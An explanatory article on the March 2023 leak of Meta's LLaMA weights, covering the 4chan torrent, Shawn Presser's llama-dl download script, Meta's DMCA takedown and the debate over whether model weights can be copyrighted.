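# Shawn Presser, llama-dl and the March 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights

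## The restricted release, the leak and the pull request

LLaMA is a family of large language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced on 24 February 2023. Meta published the code but gave the trained models only to people who applied for them. Six days later someone posted a copy on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and it soon spread well beyond the approved researchers. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, then published llama-dl, a script that downloaded the same files faster. Later in March, Meta had GitHub, a site where programmers share code, take the script down. A different GitHub user, ChristopherKing42, made a tongue-in-cheek request in Meta's own GitHub repository to add the leaked files to the official download instructions, though some accounts credit the request to Presser.

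### Weights, torrents and pull requests

A trained language model consists of code and weights. The code sets out the arithmetic and is fairly short. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers used in that arithmetic. The model learns them in training, which accounts for most of the expense. Anyone who has both the code and the weights can run the model without its maker's help or knowledge. LLaMA came in four sizes, with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. (Meta's files label the third size 30B, which confused people at the time.) At two bytes per weight, the smallest model is a file of about 13 gigabytes. Copying a model just means copying some very large files, and the maker cannot delete copies on other people's disks.

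A model has open weights when anyone may download them, even if the training data are secret or the licence forbids some uses. LLaMA did not have open weights in February 2023.

A torrent lets downloaders share files by passing pieces to one another, so there is no single server to shut off. To join, a user needs only a magnet link, a line of text containing a fingerprint of the files, which the software uses to find other people who have them. The weakness of a torrent is that it needs a "seed", somebody who has the complete files and stays connected. As Coding Horror's *Everybody Loves BitTorrent* points out, the system relies on the altruism of its users.

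A pull request is a proposal to change the files in a GitHub repository, where a project keeps its code and documentation. Anyone with an account can open one, but the files don't change unless the project's owners accept it. Even before then, the proposal has a public page within the project showing its number, title, author's username and time of opening.

### What Meta released

In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta AI wrote that it was "publicly releasing LLaMA" as part of a commitment to open science. It argued that smaller models would let people without large computing budgets do research on them. Only the code was public, under GPLv3, a standard open-source licence. Meta promised access to the weights "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people affiliated with government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. Meta said it used a non-commercial licence to "maintain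 integrity and prevent misuse", as quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

The licence allowed use "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". A post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, was titled *Meta open sources LMs competitive with Chinchilla*, but it quoted that clause and warned readers that the release was not necessarily open source as they would think of it.

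Applicants filled in a Google form. If Meta approved them, they received an email with a signed URL, a download address containing a code that the server checks, and pasted it into a script called download.sh. All this took up a few lines of the README, the introductory page of Meta's repository, which a copy titled *LLaMA* preserves: "In order to download the checkpoints and tokenizer, fill this google form". (Checkpoints are the saved weights; the tokenizer is a small file for cutting text into units the model can process.)

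It's hard to tell how carefully Meta vetted applicants. One commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *LLaMA leak and whistleblowing in pre-AGI era* got the weights very quickly after writing "None" in the required field for previous publications. But 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* relayed complaints from industry researchers and enthusiasts that Meta had turned them down for no reason they could see. These are anecdotes, and a hurried process could easily produce both results. Another LessWrong commenter thought a leak was inevitable given how Meta distributed the files. Someone else in the thread reasonably replied that OPT-175B, an earlier model that people also had to request, had not leaked.

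### The leak, hour by hour

Times on GitHub are precise and the press reports are not, so it helps to put everything into UTC.

Applicants seem to have waited several days. At 17:38 UTC on 1 March, a user asked in Meta's repository whether anyone had been approved yet. By 04:21 the next morning, another user had approval and was struggling with the download, and three minutes later a third reported running out of memory while loading the 7B model. Some people may have received their links earlier without posting about it, but Meta most likely began sending them out around 1 March. If so, the release stayed restricted for about a day.

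According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, a user called "llamanon" posted the torrent on 4chan's technology board at around 9:45 pm Indian time (16:15 UTC) on Thursday 2 March. The post was in a long-running thread for people who try out chatbots. The magazine mentions only the 7B and 65B models, but the torrent in circulation two days later held all four sizes. Presser counted 235,164,838,073 bytes, which is about the size of all four models at two bytes per weight. The smallest and largest alone would take up about 144 billion bytes.

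The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared them with the version Meta distributed and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak outright, but its spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

| Time (UTC), 2023 | Event |
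|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta announces LLaMA and takes applications for the weights |
| 1 March, 17:38 | A user asks in Meta's repository whether anyone has approval |
| 2 March, 04:21 | Another user reports having approval but failing to download |
| 2 March, about 16:15 | "llamanon" posts the torrent on 4chan |
| 2 March, 23:05 | ChristopherKing42 opens pull request 73 |
| 3 March, 22:05 | A user finds no seeds for the torrent and asks for some |
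| 4 March, 16:41 | Jainam213 opens pull request 109 |

Other accounts, including The Verge's, date the leak to 3 March. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the link appeared on 4chan "On Friday", the same day. Time zones could explain the difference for the pull request, since 23:05 UTC on 2 March was 00:05 on 3 March in Paris and Berlin. They are less likely to explain it for the 4chan post, because at 16:15 UTC it was still Thursday throughout Europe and the Americas, and Friday only in places as far east as China. The reporters were probably dating the link's spread beyond 4chan, or a later posting of it.

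Thursday has the better support. The exact hour rests on one magazine's "around", but a request to distribute the weights by torrent was in Meta's repository before Thursday was out in UTC, and it would be odd for that to come before the torrent. (GitHub does let people edit a title or add changes after opening a request, so the timestamp strictly fixes only the opening.)

### Pull request 73

The pull request is titled "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". GitHub includes the author's username in the title of each pull request's page, and a citation made on 25 March 2023 records this one's title followed by "by ChristopherKing42". Presser's GitHub username is shawwn, so the public record strongly indicates that he did not write the request.

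The pull request's deadpan joke is to treat Meta's form as just an inefficient way to distribute the weights, when Meta used it to choose who got them. The request reads like the small, helpful fixes programmers constantly send to other people's projects. It's even correct as engineering, because a torrent shifts the bandwidth cost of a huge download from the publisher to the downloaders.

Analytics India Magazine noted that the torrent link appeared alongside Meta's Google form and called this "seemingly a dig" at the application process. 80 Level quoted a description of the pull request as "a PR to replace the Google Form in the repo with it". CyberScoop also described the link as an addition, so "replace" is probably imprecise.

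The pull request was probably meant as mockery, but this is an inference, because ChristopherKing42 left the description field empty and no statement of that user's reasons has come to light.

The joke pull request also helped people find the weights. Even if Meta never accepted it, anyone could copy the link from its page in the company's own repository. On 10 March the programmer Simon Willison published instructions titled *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, which told readers they could either apply to Facebook for the weights or take the torrent link from "this cheeky pull request". A reader commenting under Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* had already remarked that the link had been there for days, and wondered whether the whole leak was a publicity stunt, though the link could equally have stayed up because Meta was slow to tidy its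 repository.

### Where Presser comes in

Before LLaMA, Presser was known for making Books3, a dataset of books for training language models, and for helping to start EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that builds openly available models. Presser's interview with The Verge on 6 March gives the impression that the work was done by people with "infinite free time", who still needed several months just to organise the training data. Presser published the transcript on GitHub as shawwn.

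In the same transcript, Presser describes hearing about LLaMA, wanting to try it and starting to download a torrent "which originated from 4chan". Presser made llama-dl out of impatience with that download. The llama-dl README, also posted by shawwn and signed with Presser's full name, likewise treats the torrent as already in circulation. Neither document mentions a pull request to Meta's repository.

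Presser's silence about making the pull request is weak evidence, though a little stronger than such silence usually is. Presser released the script, announced it and gave the interview under a real name, and a joke in a pull request would have been less risky than any of these. No pull request by Presser to Meta's repository has turned up, and number 73 is under another person's name. An archived list of the repository's issues and pull requests omits usernames and skips some numbers, so it can't rule out an unrelated fix by Presser.

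The mix-up is understandable because several people did similar things within a few days, most of them under pseudonyms. 80 Level made a related mistake at the time, writing that "the leaker" had put up the pull request, although nothing on record connects llamanon with ChristopherKing42. It also credited the "alleged leaker" with describing the repository as a minimal, hackable and readable example for loading the models, a phrase that comes from Meta's README. The Verge was more careful, describing Presser as someone who had "helped distribute the leaked model", which is accurate and does not identify the leaker.

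### Pull request 109 and Hugging Face

By the weekend the torrent was hard to download. One user found no seeds on Friday evening, and early on Saturday 4 March another waited half an hour for the download to start. Presser measured a speed of about 11 megabytes per second that day, at which the full set would take about six hours.

At 16:41 UTC the user Jainam213 opened pull request 109, "Download weights from huggingface to help us save bandwith" [sic], explaining that "The torrent seed is extremely slow this should definitely help out". The request pointed to copies on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Analytics India Magazine mentions a second pull request with a torrent link to alternative weights. It may well mean this one, in which case it is wrong about the torrent link.

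Hugging Face's servers could deliver the files without waiting for volunteers, but they also gave Meta somebody to write to. On 6 March Meta asked the company to remove the repositories that Jainam213 had linked, and Hugging Face complied. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, posted the staff notice, which gave Meta's complaint as "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties", and cautioned users against uploading the weights. Vice attributed the notice to GitHub, apparently by mistake, since Delangue runs Hugging Face and the notice concerns a "published model", which is what Hugging Face hosts. Meta sent GitHub a separate copyright notice about llama-dl two weeks later.

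### Who leaked the files

GitHub's records are good evidence of which account opened a pull request, when, and in what words, but not of why. They also don't identify llamanon, who acted on a site where people post anonymously.

Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the torrent's files, and that Meta used such codes specifically to catch leakers. Presser, who found the identifier, described it in the shawwn transcript as the personal download link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant, and said it had been included by accident and still worked. Presser doubted that the leaker was a Meta employee and expected that the company could find the applicant by checking its list of links.

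That is a reasonable guess by someone outside Meta about how the company's system worked. Even a perfect match would identify only the person who received the link, and that person might have passed the link or the files to a colleague before anything reached 4chan. Meta refused to answer when The Verge asked about the origin of the leak.

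## How llama-dl worked and the reasons Presser gave

llama-dl was a small repository in Presser's own GitHub account, with a download script and a README. It was separate from pull request 73, which ChristopherKing42 had opened in Meta's repository two days earlier. Presser kept revising the README over the first few days, and several early versions survive, so it's possible to watch both the script and Presser's opinion of LLaMA change.

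### A working link inside the torrent

Presser first tried to download the weights by torrent. That was going to take more than 16 hours, according to shawwn's transcript of the interview with The Verge, so Presser began looking through the files that had already arrived. One of them was Meta's download script, which still contained the leaker's personal link. The link still worked, so anyone who ran the script could download the weights directly from Meta at up to 220 megabytes per second.

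Presser tweeted about this and published llama-dl. At first, the script only downloaded the files from Meta. In the first README (shawwn, *llama-dl*, 2023), Presser invited "fellow scientists and hackers" to enjoy the link until Facebook noticed.

Running a stranger's script is risky, and Presser took some trouble over this. The download instructions pointed to one fixed version of the script, with a fingerprint to identify it, so that somebody who broke into the account couldn't swap in another. Presser also opened the downloaded folder in torrent software, which compares every piece with the torrent's own fingerprints and fetches whatever is missing or wrong. The software began sharing the files immediately, which meant that they matched. (Readers who repeated this check would also have become seeds, which the torrent badly needed.)

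Presser told The Verge that Meta closed the link within two hours, but it may have taken nearer four. The ID number of the announcement tweet, which Presser linked in a later README, encodes a posting time of 10:34 pm on 4 March, US Central time. Presser's note that Meta had closed the link, in a revision of the README, is marked 2:43 am. The repository may have gone up some time after the tweet, because Presser also wrote that the link lasted "a couple hours after this repo went live".

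Presser was partying with friends at the time and at first gave up, but then went down to the basement and copied everything to R2, a storage service from the internet company Cloudflare. R2 has no egress fee, which most storage companies charge for each gigabyte that leaves their servers. Such fees make it expensive to give away very large files. At five cents a gigabyte, sharing one full set of LLaMA weights would cost about $12, and a thousand sets about $12,000. Presser had run into egress fees before, when distributing a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 for a chess project, and had seen somebody else use R2 to share a model.

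The copy was ready by 3:58 am. That is 75 minutes after the earlier note, where Presser remembered 90.

After the move to R2, Presser was distributing the weights rather than just pointing out a hole in Meta's own system. Meta could have closed that hole by itself, but to stop the distribution it would have to go to somebody else, as it did with the takedown notice later that month.

### How fast it was

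The 65B model accounted for more than half of the 235 billion bytes. Dividing the total by the download times gives the average speeds.

| Source of the files | Time for all four models | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's link (Presser's timing) | 19 min 21 s | about 200 MB/s |
| Presser's copy on R2 (Presser's timing) | 98 min 13 s | about 40 MB/s |
| Presser's copy on R2 (cutkosky's timing) | 91 to 98 min | 40 to 43 MB/s |
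| Torrent, going by the README | about 6 hours (estimate) | 11 MB/s |
| Torrent, going by the interview | over 16 hours (estimate) | about 4 MB/s or less |

A university user, cutkosky, independently timed a llama-dl download. On 24 May 2023 cutkosky filled in Meta's form, had heard nothing by the next day, and turned to llama-dl. In *Trying out llama.cpp on the SCC* (2023), cutkosky recorded starting at 10:59 am and finishing between 12:30 and 12:37 pm, "just as advertised". The 7B files still had timestamps of 04:36 to 04:42 on 5 March. If the university's computers were on US Eastern time, those timestamps fall within the 75 minutes when Presser was copying.

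In the first README, Presser put the download speed from Meta's link at "around 200 MB/s" in one place and at an average of 120 MB/s in another. The timed run supports 200 MB/s. At 120 MB/s the download would have taken 33 minutes, close to the half hour Presser mentioned to The Verge, so the first download may have been slower than the timed one.

The two torrent estimates are further apart, though both could be accurate, since a torrent's speed depends on who is sharing at the time. The estimate of how much llama-dl helped depends on which one is used. The R2 copy was 3.6 times as fast as a torrent running at 11 MB/s, but about ten times as fast as one that would take 16 hours. Presser used the smaller figure in the README once Meta's link was gone.

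### Bad output and bad settings

LLaMA had a poor reputation in the first days after the leak, and people were posting bad output on Twitter. Presser initially suspected that this was partly because hardly anyone had hardware that could run the 65B model. By 6 March Presser was blaming Meta's sample code.

At each step, a language model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and separate code called the sampler picks one. The sampler's main setting is the temperature, T. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If one token is ten times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is about 18 times as likely at 0.8 and about 27 times as likely at 0.7. Lower temperatures therefore give safer and duller text.

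The sampler can also discard unlikely tokens before choosing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, so the number varies. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that a p of 0.9 may need only two tokens when the probability is concentrated in a few, and dozens or hundreds when it is spread out. A repetition penalty lowers the chances of tokens that have already appeared, because models of this kind easily get stuck repeating one sentence.

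Meta's code used top-p, a temperature of 0.8 and no repetition penalty. Presser disliked all three settings, especially the lack of a repetition penalty, because without one the model would "yammer on and on" about the same thing. After changing the settings one by one, Presser thought LLaMA was "something incredible".

Presser was probably right about repetition. The claim that a temperature of 0.8 is "way too high" and 0.7 "perfect" is less certain, and Presser gave no measurements of how much each change helped. shawwn's README approvingly quotes the Hacker News user MacsHeadroom, who also blamed the penalty and the temperature but got the best results by setting both "fairly high". In May, llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers, still had a default temperature of 0.8, along with top-k sampling and a repetition penalty, and cutkosky used it to get perfectly readable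 stories from the smallest model. But Meta's example code for Llama 2, the next version, set the temperature at 0.6 and still didn't include a repetition penalty. Llama 2 is a different model, so that is only weak support for Presser.

On 7 March Presser updated the README with a link to the improved sampler and wrote that nobody had been able to get anything good out of LLaMA until then. This was an exaggeration. Two days earlier, Presser had posted a comment lower on the same page in which MacsHeadroom called the output "at least as good as davinci", the largest GPT-3 model.

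### A higher opinion of LLaMA

In the first README, Presser wrote that LLaMA "probably isn't OpenAI-grade". Presser thought a company that depends on a model commercially would train it better than an academic group would, and the 30B model had seemed unable to identify Captain Picard. Within two days, with the new settings, Presser felt that LLaMA was "very close to DaVinci". During a couple of hours of Star Trek prompts, it had produced a full autobiography of the android Data and got most of the details right.

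That is weak evidence either way, and Presser hadn't yet measured how well LLaMA wrote code. Meta's benchmarks were better evidence. According to the summary Willison quoted in *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, the 13B model beat GPT-3 on most of them and the 65B model was competitive with the best models of the time. Presser saw no reason to doubt Meta's results. But the last version of the README still says LLaMA isn't OpenAI-grade, although it also reports that better settings made the model's output much better.

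Presser based some forecasts on the higher estimate. ChatGPT was GPT-3 with extra training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. If LLaMA was about as good as GPT-3, everyone could have their own ChatGPT once somebody repeated that extra training. Presser expected this within two years at most, hoped for one, and was "100%" sure of it within a decade. Presser predicted that the model would run on a laptop, read its owner's email, and make phone calls to book doctor's appointments or deal with AT&T's billing department.

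### Tools for everyone, and a model already loose

Presser's main reason for publishing llama-dl was fairness. Presser wrote that "power to the people" was an overused trope, but that individual hackers ought to be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. Presser had earlier created the Books3 dataset for a similar reason, to give independent developers "OpenAI-grade training data", according to The Atlantic's *Revealed* (2023).

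It helped that individuals could now use LLaMA. The 65B model normally needed eight A100s, which are expensive data-centre processors, but MacsHeadroom had fitted it onto one, rented for $1.50 an hour, by storing each weight in one byte instead of two. However, Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people didn't own hardware that could run the largest model.

This is a reasonable argument for wider access, but it doesn't follow that anyone who disagrees with a release policy may override it. llama-dl let users skip Meta's application, which required them to identify themselves and agree to a licence. Biderman also objected that it becomes harder for anyone to release things if people don't respect the terms on which a company shares its models. That should worry Presser in particular, because independent researchers could end up with less access than before.

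Presser also argued that personal opinions about the leak hardly mattered. LLaMA was already available, the torrent wasn't going anywhere, and "determined hackers can get it themselves anyway". This is hard to square with the interview, where Presser assumed that thousands of people had been able to download LLaMA thanks to the R2 copy and found that "very gratifying". If they would all have got it anyway, Presser had only saved them a few hours' wait. (The thousands are a guess, apparently from the 140,000 views of the announcement tweet. Presser gave no count of downloads.)

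The two statements can be reconciled with an argument Presser didn't make. Somebody determined would leave the torrent running overnight, so the people llama-dl added would mostly have been curious and impatient, as Presser was. If misuse takes dedication, as Presser also believed, these are the people least likely to do harm. That's a decent defence of llama-dl, but it means accepting that the script gave more people the weights.

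The torrent was also less reliable than "isn't going anywhere" suggests. A user had found no seeds on 3 March, and Presser was asking readers to help. The weights stayed available because enough people chose to keep sharing them, and each of them could have said that others would do it anyway.

### Whether LLaMA was dangerous

People were already calling the leak dangerous, and Presser had heard similar warnings about GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, for several months because it was worried about misuse. Four years later, Presser wrote, no one really cared about that model any more, and it certainly hadn't caused harm on a wide scale. Presser doubted that LLaMA would cause such harm.

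This comparison was more convincing while Presser still thought LLaMA was mediocre. GPT-2 may have been harmless because it wasn't good enough to be very useful to anyone, including criminals. The largest LLaMA has 43 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and if it really is close to GPT-3, GPT-2's record is a poor guide to it. The comparison still supports the weaker point that people had predicted disaster before and been wrong.

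GPT-3 would have been a better precedent. It had been in use for more than two years, and the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in The Verge, knew of no documented cases of the widespread malicious use of language models that others had predicted. But OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own servers and could cut off people who abused it, which nobody can do to someone who has a copy of the weights.

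Presser didn't think everything should be public. Presser said "AI alarmists" like to ask whether you would want random people experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basement. Presser answered, "No, but we're not there yet", and admitted that this might become dangerous within the next ten years.

If some models are too dangerous to release, as Presser concedes here, someone has to identify them beforehand, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Presser seems not to have noticed this implication, and didn't suggest how to do it. In the next paragraph of the README, Presser wrote that no one had really been able to try the full 65B model yet. So Presser was guessing, perhaps correctly, that LLaMA was safe enough before seeing what the largest version could do.

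When The Verge asked about the dangers, Presser replied that it's hard to use a language model for evil because it takes "talent, dedication, and time", which bad actors tend not to have. Presser immediately thought of a counterexample, though. A phone assistant that books doctor's appointments could also call grandmothers and trick them into giving away their bank details. People like Kitboga, who wastes phone scammers' time on video, can fight such scams now because the callers are human and wasting their time keeps them from other victims, whereas a program could make calls all day, every day.

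It's a good counterexample, because bad actors supposedly lack time, among other things, and automation saves them time. Talent isn't much of a barrier either if one person can do the difficult part for everybody else. DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA* (2023) gives a mild example: the software engineer Alfredo Ortega turned the 13B model into a chatbot on the chat service Discord, and other users got it to produce hate speech. (Ortega said that this copy of the model was a legitimate download.) Presser also expected LLaMA to be as polished as ChatGPT within a year or two, and if he was right, the skill barrier would last only until then.

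On the phone scams, Presser argued that every new technology causes problems. People can use the telephone, radio and the internet for evil too, but hardly anyone would give them up. Presser said AI would give each child a personal teacher, or a guitar tutor that never gets tired, and that the gains would outweigh the harms "by at least 10 to 1, if not a hundred or a thousand".

Presser gave no evidence for these numbers, and a range from ten to a thousand looks more like an expression of confidence than an estimate. Most people would rather keep the telephone, but they would also keep it if its benefits were only twice its harms. Choosing technologies that people like also makes it easy to show a good record, and the list left out nuclear weapons, which Presser had mentioned in the README.

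Even a correct ratio of good to harm for AI as a whole wouldn't settle whether leaking LLaMA was a good idea. A company's chatbot could teach a child guitar without a leak. llama-dl should be judged by the extra good and extra harm from making these particular weights public, or from spreading them a bit faster. Both are much smaller than the totals Presser had in mind, and the ratio between them could be almost anything.

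### Presser's later views

Six months later Presser was mostly arguing about training data. A Danish anti-piracy group was pressing websites to delete Books3, and Presser told Wired, in *The Battle Over Books3 Could Change AI Forever* (2023), that without such datasets "only billion-dollar corporations" would be able to create large language models. This was the earlier fairness argument, applied to making models instead of running them. llama-dl had given people a finished model from one of those corporations, Meta, which had trained LLaMA partly on Books3. A dataset meant for small developers had therefore also helped one of the biggest companies in the field.

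Presser still thought that releasing Books3 was right, but admitted not having thought enough about the implications. Presser was in contact with Spawning, a startup that helps people keep their work out of training data, and said it was "totally reasonable" for people to ask others not to use their work. Meta had asked for much the same thing with LLaMA's weights. Presser might reply that a novelist deserves more consideration than Meta, or that Meta had little claim to a model built from other people's books, but Wired's article doesn't discuss this.

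No later statement by Presser about open models is known, so it's unclear whether Presser would still answer "we're not there yet" in 2026.

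## Meta's takedown notice and the claim to own model weights

Meta closed its own download link within hours of Presser's tweet but left the llama-dl repository alone for another two weeks. It then sent GitHub a takedown notice dated 20 March (Meta, 2023), which OpSec Online, a brand-protection company, had written on its behalf. By the following evening (UTC), GitHub had added the notice to its public archive of such notices, noting that it had processed the complaint against 403 repositories.

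### One notice, 403 repositories

OpSec identified the copyrighted work as "LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI)", linked to Meta's announcement, and gave Presser's repository as the only location of the infringement. OpSec did not mention ChristopherKing42's pull request.

The notice does not mention weights either. But Meta had published LLaMA's code under a licence that lets anyone copy it, so the complaint only makes sense if it was about the weights. OpSec accused GitHub of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading and/or streaming" of Meta's content. Language models aren't streamed, so OpSec probably adapted a form letter about films or music.

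The takedown covered 403 repositories because of how GitHub treats forks, which are users' own copies of somebody else's repository. According to its guide to the DMCA, GitHub normally leaves forks up when it disables the original, because they belong to other people who may have changed them. It may make an exception when the network has more than a hundred repositories and the claimant states, based on a "representative number" of forks, that most infringe as much as the original. OpSec used GitHub's suggested wording for this statement verbatim, and GitHub disabled Presser's repository and the 402 others.

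So nobody had to look at all 403, and OpSec didn't say how many it had checked. The takedown was still big by GitHub's standards. DMCA notices removed 20,517 projects from the site in 2023, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 20517 GitHub Projects Last Year* (2024). If that total includes forks, this notice accounts for about 2% of it.

OpSec also asked GitHub to confirm that it had taken "appropriate actions" against the account holder. Presser had predicted in the README that Meta wouldn't risk its reputation by going after people who used the link. The notice doesn't contradict that, since OpSec was targeting the person distributing the files.

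### A script with no weights in it

The weights were in Presser's Cloudflare storage, not in the llama-dl repository, so GitHub could not delete any copies by taking the repository down. Anyone who had saved the script could keep using it as long as the Cloudflare copy stayed up.

This matters legally too, because copyright is mainly a right to control copies, and the repository didn't contain a copy of the model. The script was a list of commands and addresses. In GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, the company tells claimants that web addresses generally aren't copyrightable. (Presser's script apparently began as Meta's own download script, but Meta had made that public with the rest of the code.)

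Meta's better argument would be that Presser was helping other people to infringe, which is presumably what "facilitating" meant. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* warns users that distributing software can itself be infringement if it induces others to infringe. Presser would have had trouble denying this, because the repository's README offered "a high-speed download of LLaMA". Presser had also copied the weights directly by putting a full set on Cloudflare's servers. Presser could reasonably answer the word "hosting" by pointing out that the repository contained no weights, but answering the whole complaint required showing that Meta had no copyright in them.

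### Notice and counter-notice

A host that follows the DMCA's procedure isn't liable for infringing material that its users upload. Otherwise a single claim could cost it up to $150,000. The steps, as GitHub describes them, are these:

1. The copyright owner checks that it owns the work and that the use is neither authorised nor fair use (copying that the law allows without permission), then sends a notice.
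2. GitHub checks that the notice has all the required parts, publishes it with personal details removed, and passes it to the user.
3. If the complaint covers the whole repository, GitHub disables it promptly. If it covers only part, the user gets about one business day to fix the problem.
4. The user may send a counter-notice, swearing under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake.
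5. GitHub forwards this to the copyright owner, who has 10 to 14 days to sue. If the owner doesn't, GitHub restores the repository.

GitHub never decides who is right in a takedown dispute, so neither the removal of llama-dl nor its return is evidence of whether Meta had a copyright in the weights.

A user who sends a counter-notice takes more personal risk than the sender of the takedown notice. OpSec swore that it had authority to act for the rights owner, but stated only a "good faith belief" that the use was unauthorised. The user must give a name, address and telephone number, and agree to the jurisdiction of a federal court.

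GitHub reviews complaints more closely when they allege that a program circumvents an access control. Its technical and legal experts examine the claim, and if they can't tell whether it is valid, the code stays up. Meta might have filed such a complaint over the leaked link, but by 20 March the script no longer used that link, and OpSec sent an ordinary copyright notice.

### The draft counter-notice and the return of llama-dl

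A page in Presser's account on Gist, GitHub's service for sharing short texts, contains an instruction to draft a counterclaim on the basis that nobody can copyright neural networks trained on public data, followed by Meta's notice and a draft reply dated 31 March 2023. The instruction looks like a chatbot prompt, and the reply, with its placeholders "[Your Name]" and "[Your Address]", looks like a chatbot's output, though the page doesn't identify a chatbot.

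Nothing on the page shows that Presser sent the draft. GitHub couldn't have accepted it as written, because a valid counter-notice needs real contact details and a signature.

There is better evidence that Presser sent a counter-notice of some kind. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising an article by Kali Hays of Business Insider, says that the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that the material didn't qualify for copyright, that GitHub then restored it, and that Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action. The account is second-hand and slightly garbled, since it describes the uploaded material as "some of the specifications" of Llama. But the argument matches the draft, and copies of the repository stored in 2024 and in November 2025 show that it was readable again.

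The date llama-dl returned to GitHub is unknown. If Presser sent a counter-notice on 31 March, GitHub would have restored it between about 10 and 14 April. It was probably back by 25 May, when cutkosky used the script, though cutkosky may have got the script from somewhere else.

The counter-notice has not turned up, although GitHub says it publishes every complete one, so Presser's final wording is also unknown. It is unclear whether the counter-notice covered the other 402 repositories. A counter-notice has to give the address of each repository it contests, and this one may have listed only Presser's.

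Legal scholars Henderson and Lemley (2025) write in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that Meta eventually gave up sending takedown requests as the model spread and people began to contest the requests. That is plausible, since a lawsuit could have led a judge to rule that Meta had no copyright in the weights, though Meta did not concede this by not suing.

### The draft's four arguments

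The draft's first argument is that most of LLaMA's training data was "already in the public domain". This confuses the public domain with public availability. Material is in the public domain when no copyright covers it, usually because the copyright has expired. A novel on a pirate site is publicly available, but its author still owns it.

Presser was well placed to notice the mistake. Copyhype (2024) quotes a report that Presser made Books3 in 2020 by scraping the library of Bibliotik, a pirate site, and that Meta had just admitted in court to training Llama on "portions of Books3". Meta had already named the dataset in its paper on LLaMA. The argument would fail even if all the data had been in the public domain, because a new work made from public-domain material, such as a recent translation of Homer, can have its own copyright.

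The second argument is that copyright doesn't cover the weights because neural networks learn facts and ideas. Copyright doesn't cover facts or ideas, but it does cover how they are expressed, so a textbook's author owns its wording. The argument therefore holds only if the weights aren't somebody's expression of what the model learned, which the draft just assumes.

Under the merger doctrine, courts refuse to protect an expression when there are only one or two ways to express the idea, since whoever owned the expression would in effect own the idea. The doctrine fits weights badly, because many different sets of weights can do the same job. If Meta trained LLaMA again from a different random start, it would get billions of different numbers and a model that behaved in much the same way. One can even shuffle the n hidden units in a layer, together with their weights, in n! ways without changing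 the output.

The last argument, that weights are functional, is the best of the four. US copyright law excludes any "process, system, method of operation", and weights exist to make a program work. But software is functional too, and copyright covers it. Henderson and Lemley point out that the defendants who won on this ground had generally copied one functional element, such as an interface, rather than a whole program. Copying a complete program infringes even when it consists of ones and zeros that no human can read, and llama-dl's users copied LLaMA's weights in full.

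Henderson and Lemley still think weights are different from ordinary software, because its ones and zeros are a translation of something a programmer wrote, and nobody wrote the weights. The draft doesn't make this argument about authorship.

### Whether the weights have an author

US copyright requires a human author and at least a little creativity. Training starts with weights set to random numbers. A program measures the model's error L in predicting the next token, then changes each weight w to w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small step size. This moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. Meta's engineers chose the method, the data and η, but they did not choose the final value of any weight.

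On 16 March 2023, four days before Meta's notice, the US Copyright Office published guidance on AI-generated material. It said it would not register work that a machine produces automatically without creative input from a human, and it compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley apply the same comparison to training, and think an engineer's control over the weights is at least as indirect as a user's control over a chatbot's poem.

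Meta's best argument is that its engineers made many choices. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make someone the author of the weights. Photography is a helpful precedent. A camera also works mechanically, but the US Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph in 1884 because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and light.

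The analogy is weaker than it looks because the photographer's arrangement is visible in the picture, whereas engineers mostly choose settings for a functional reason, to lower the model's error. It might work better for a model deliberately trained to express a particular outlook, but LLaMA was meant to predict text well in general.

Meta could also claim the training data as a compilation. A collection can have its own copyright if someone selected or arranged it creatively, even when other people own the contents. But Henderson and Lemley doubt that automatically filtering a huge scrape of the web is creative enough, and the United States, unlike the European Union, has no separate right in databases. Even if Meta owned a copyright in the collection, it would cover the weights only if they were substantially similar to the collection, and a file of numbers doesn't much resemble a collection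 of texts.

All this makes it more likely than not that Meta had no US copyright in LLaMA's weights. cosmojg, a Hacker News commenter, wrote in July 2026 that weights have no copyright, but conceded that the point had "yet to be fully tested in court". cosmojg cited *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that an author must be human. But Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, whereas Meta would name its engineers as the authors. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, classes weights as neither expressive works nor inventions, the two usual categories.

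### Contract and trade secrets

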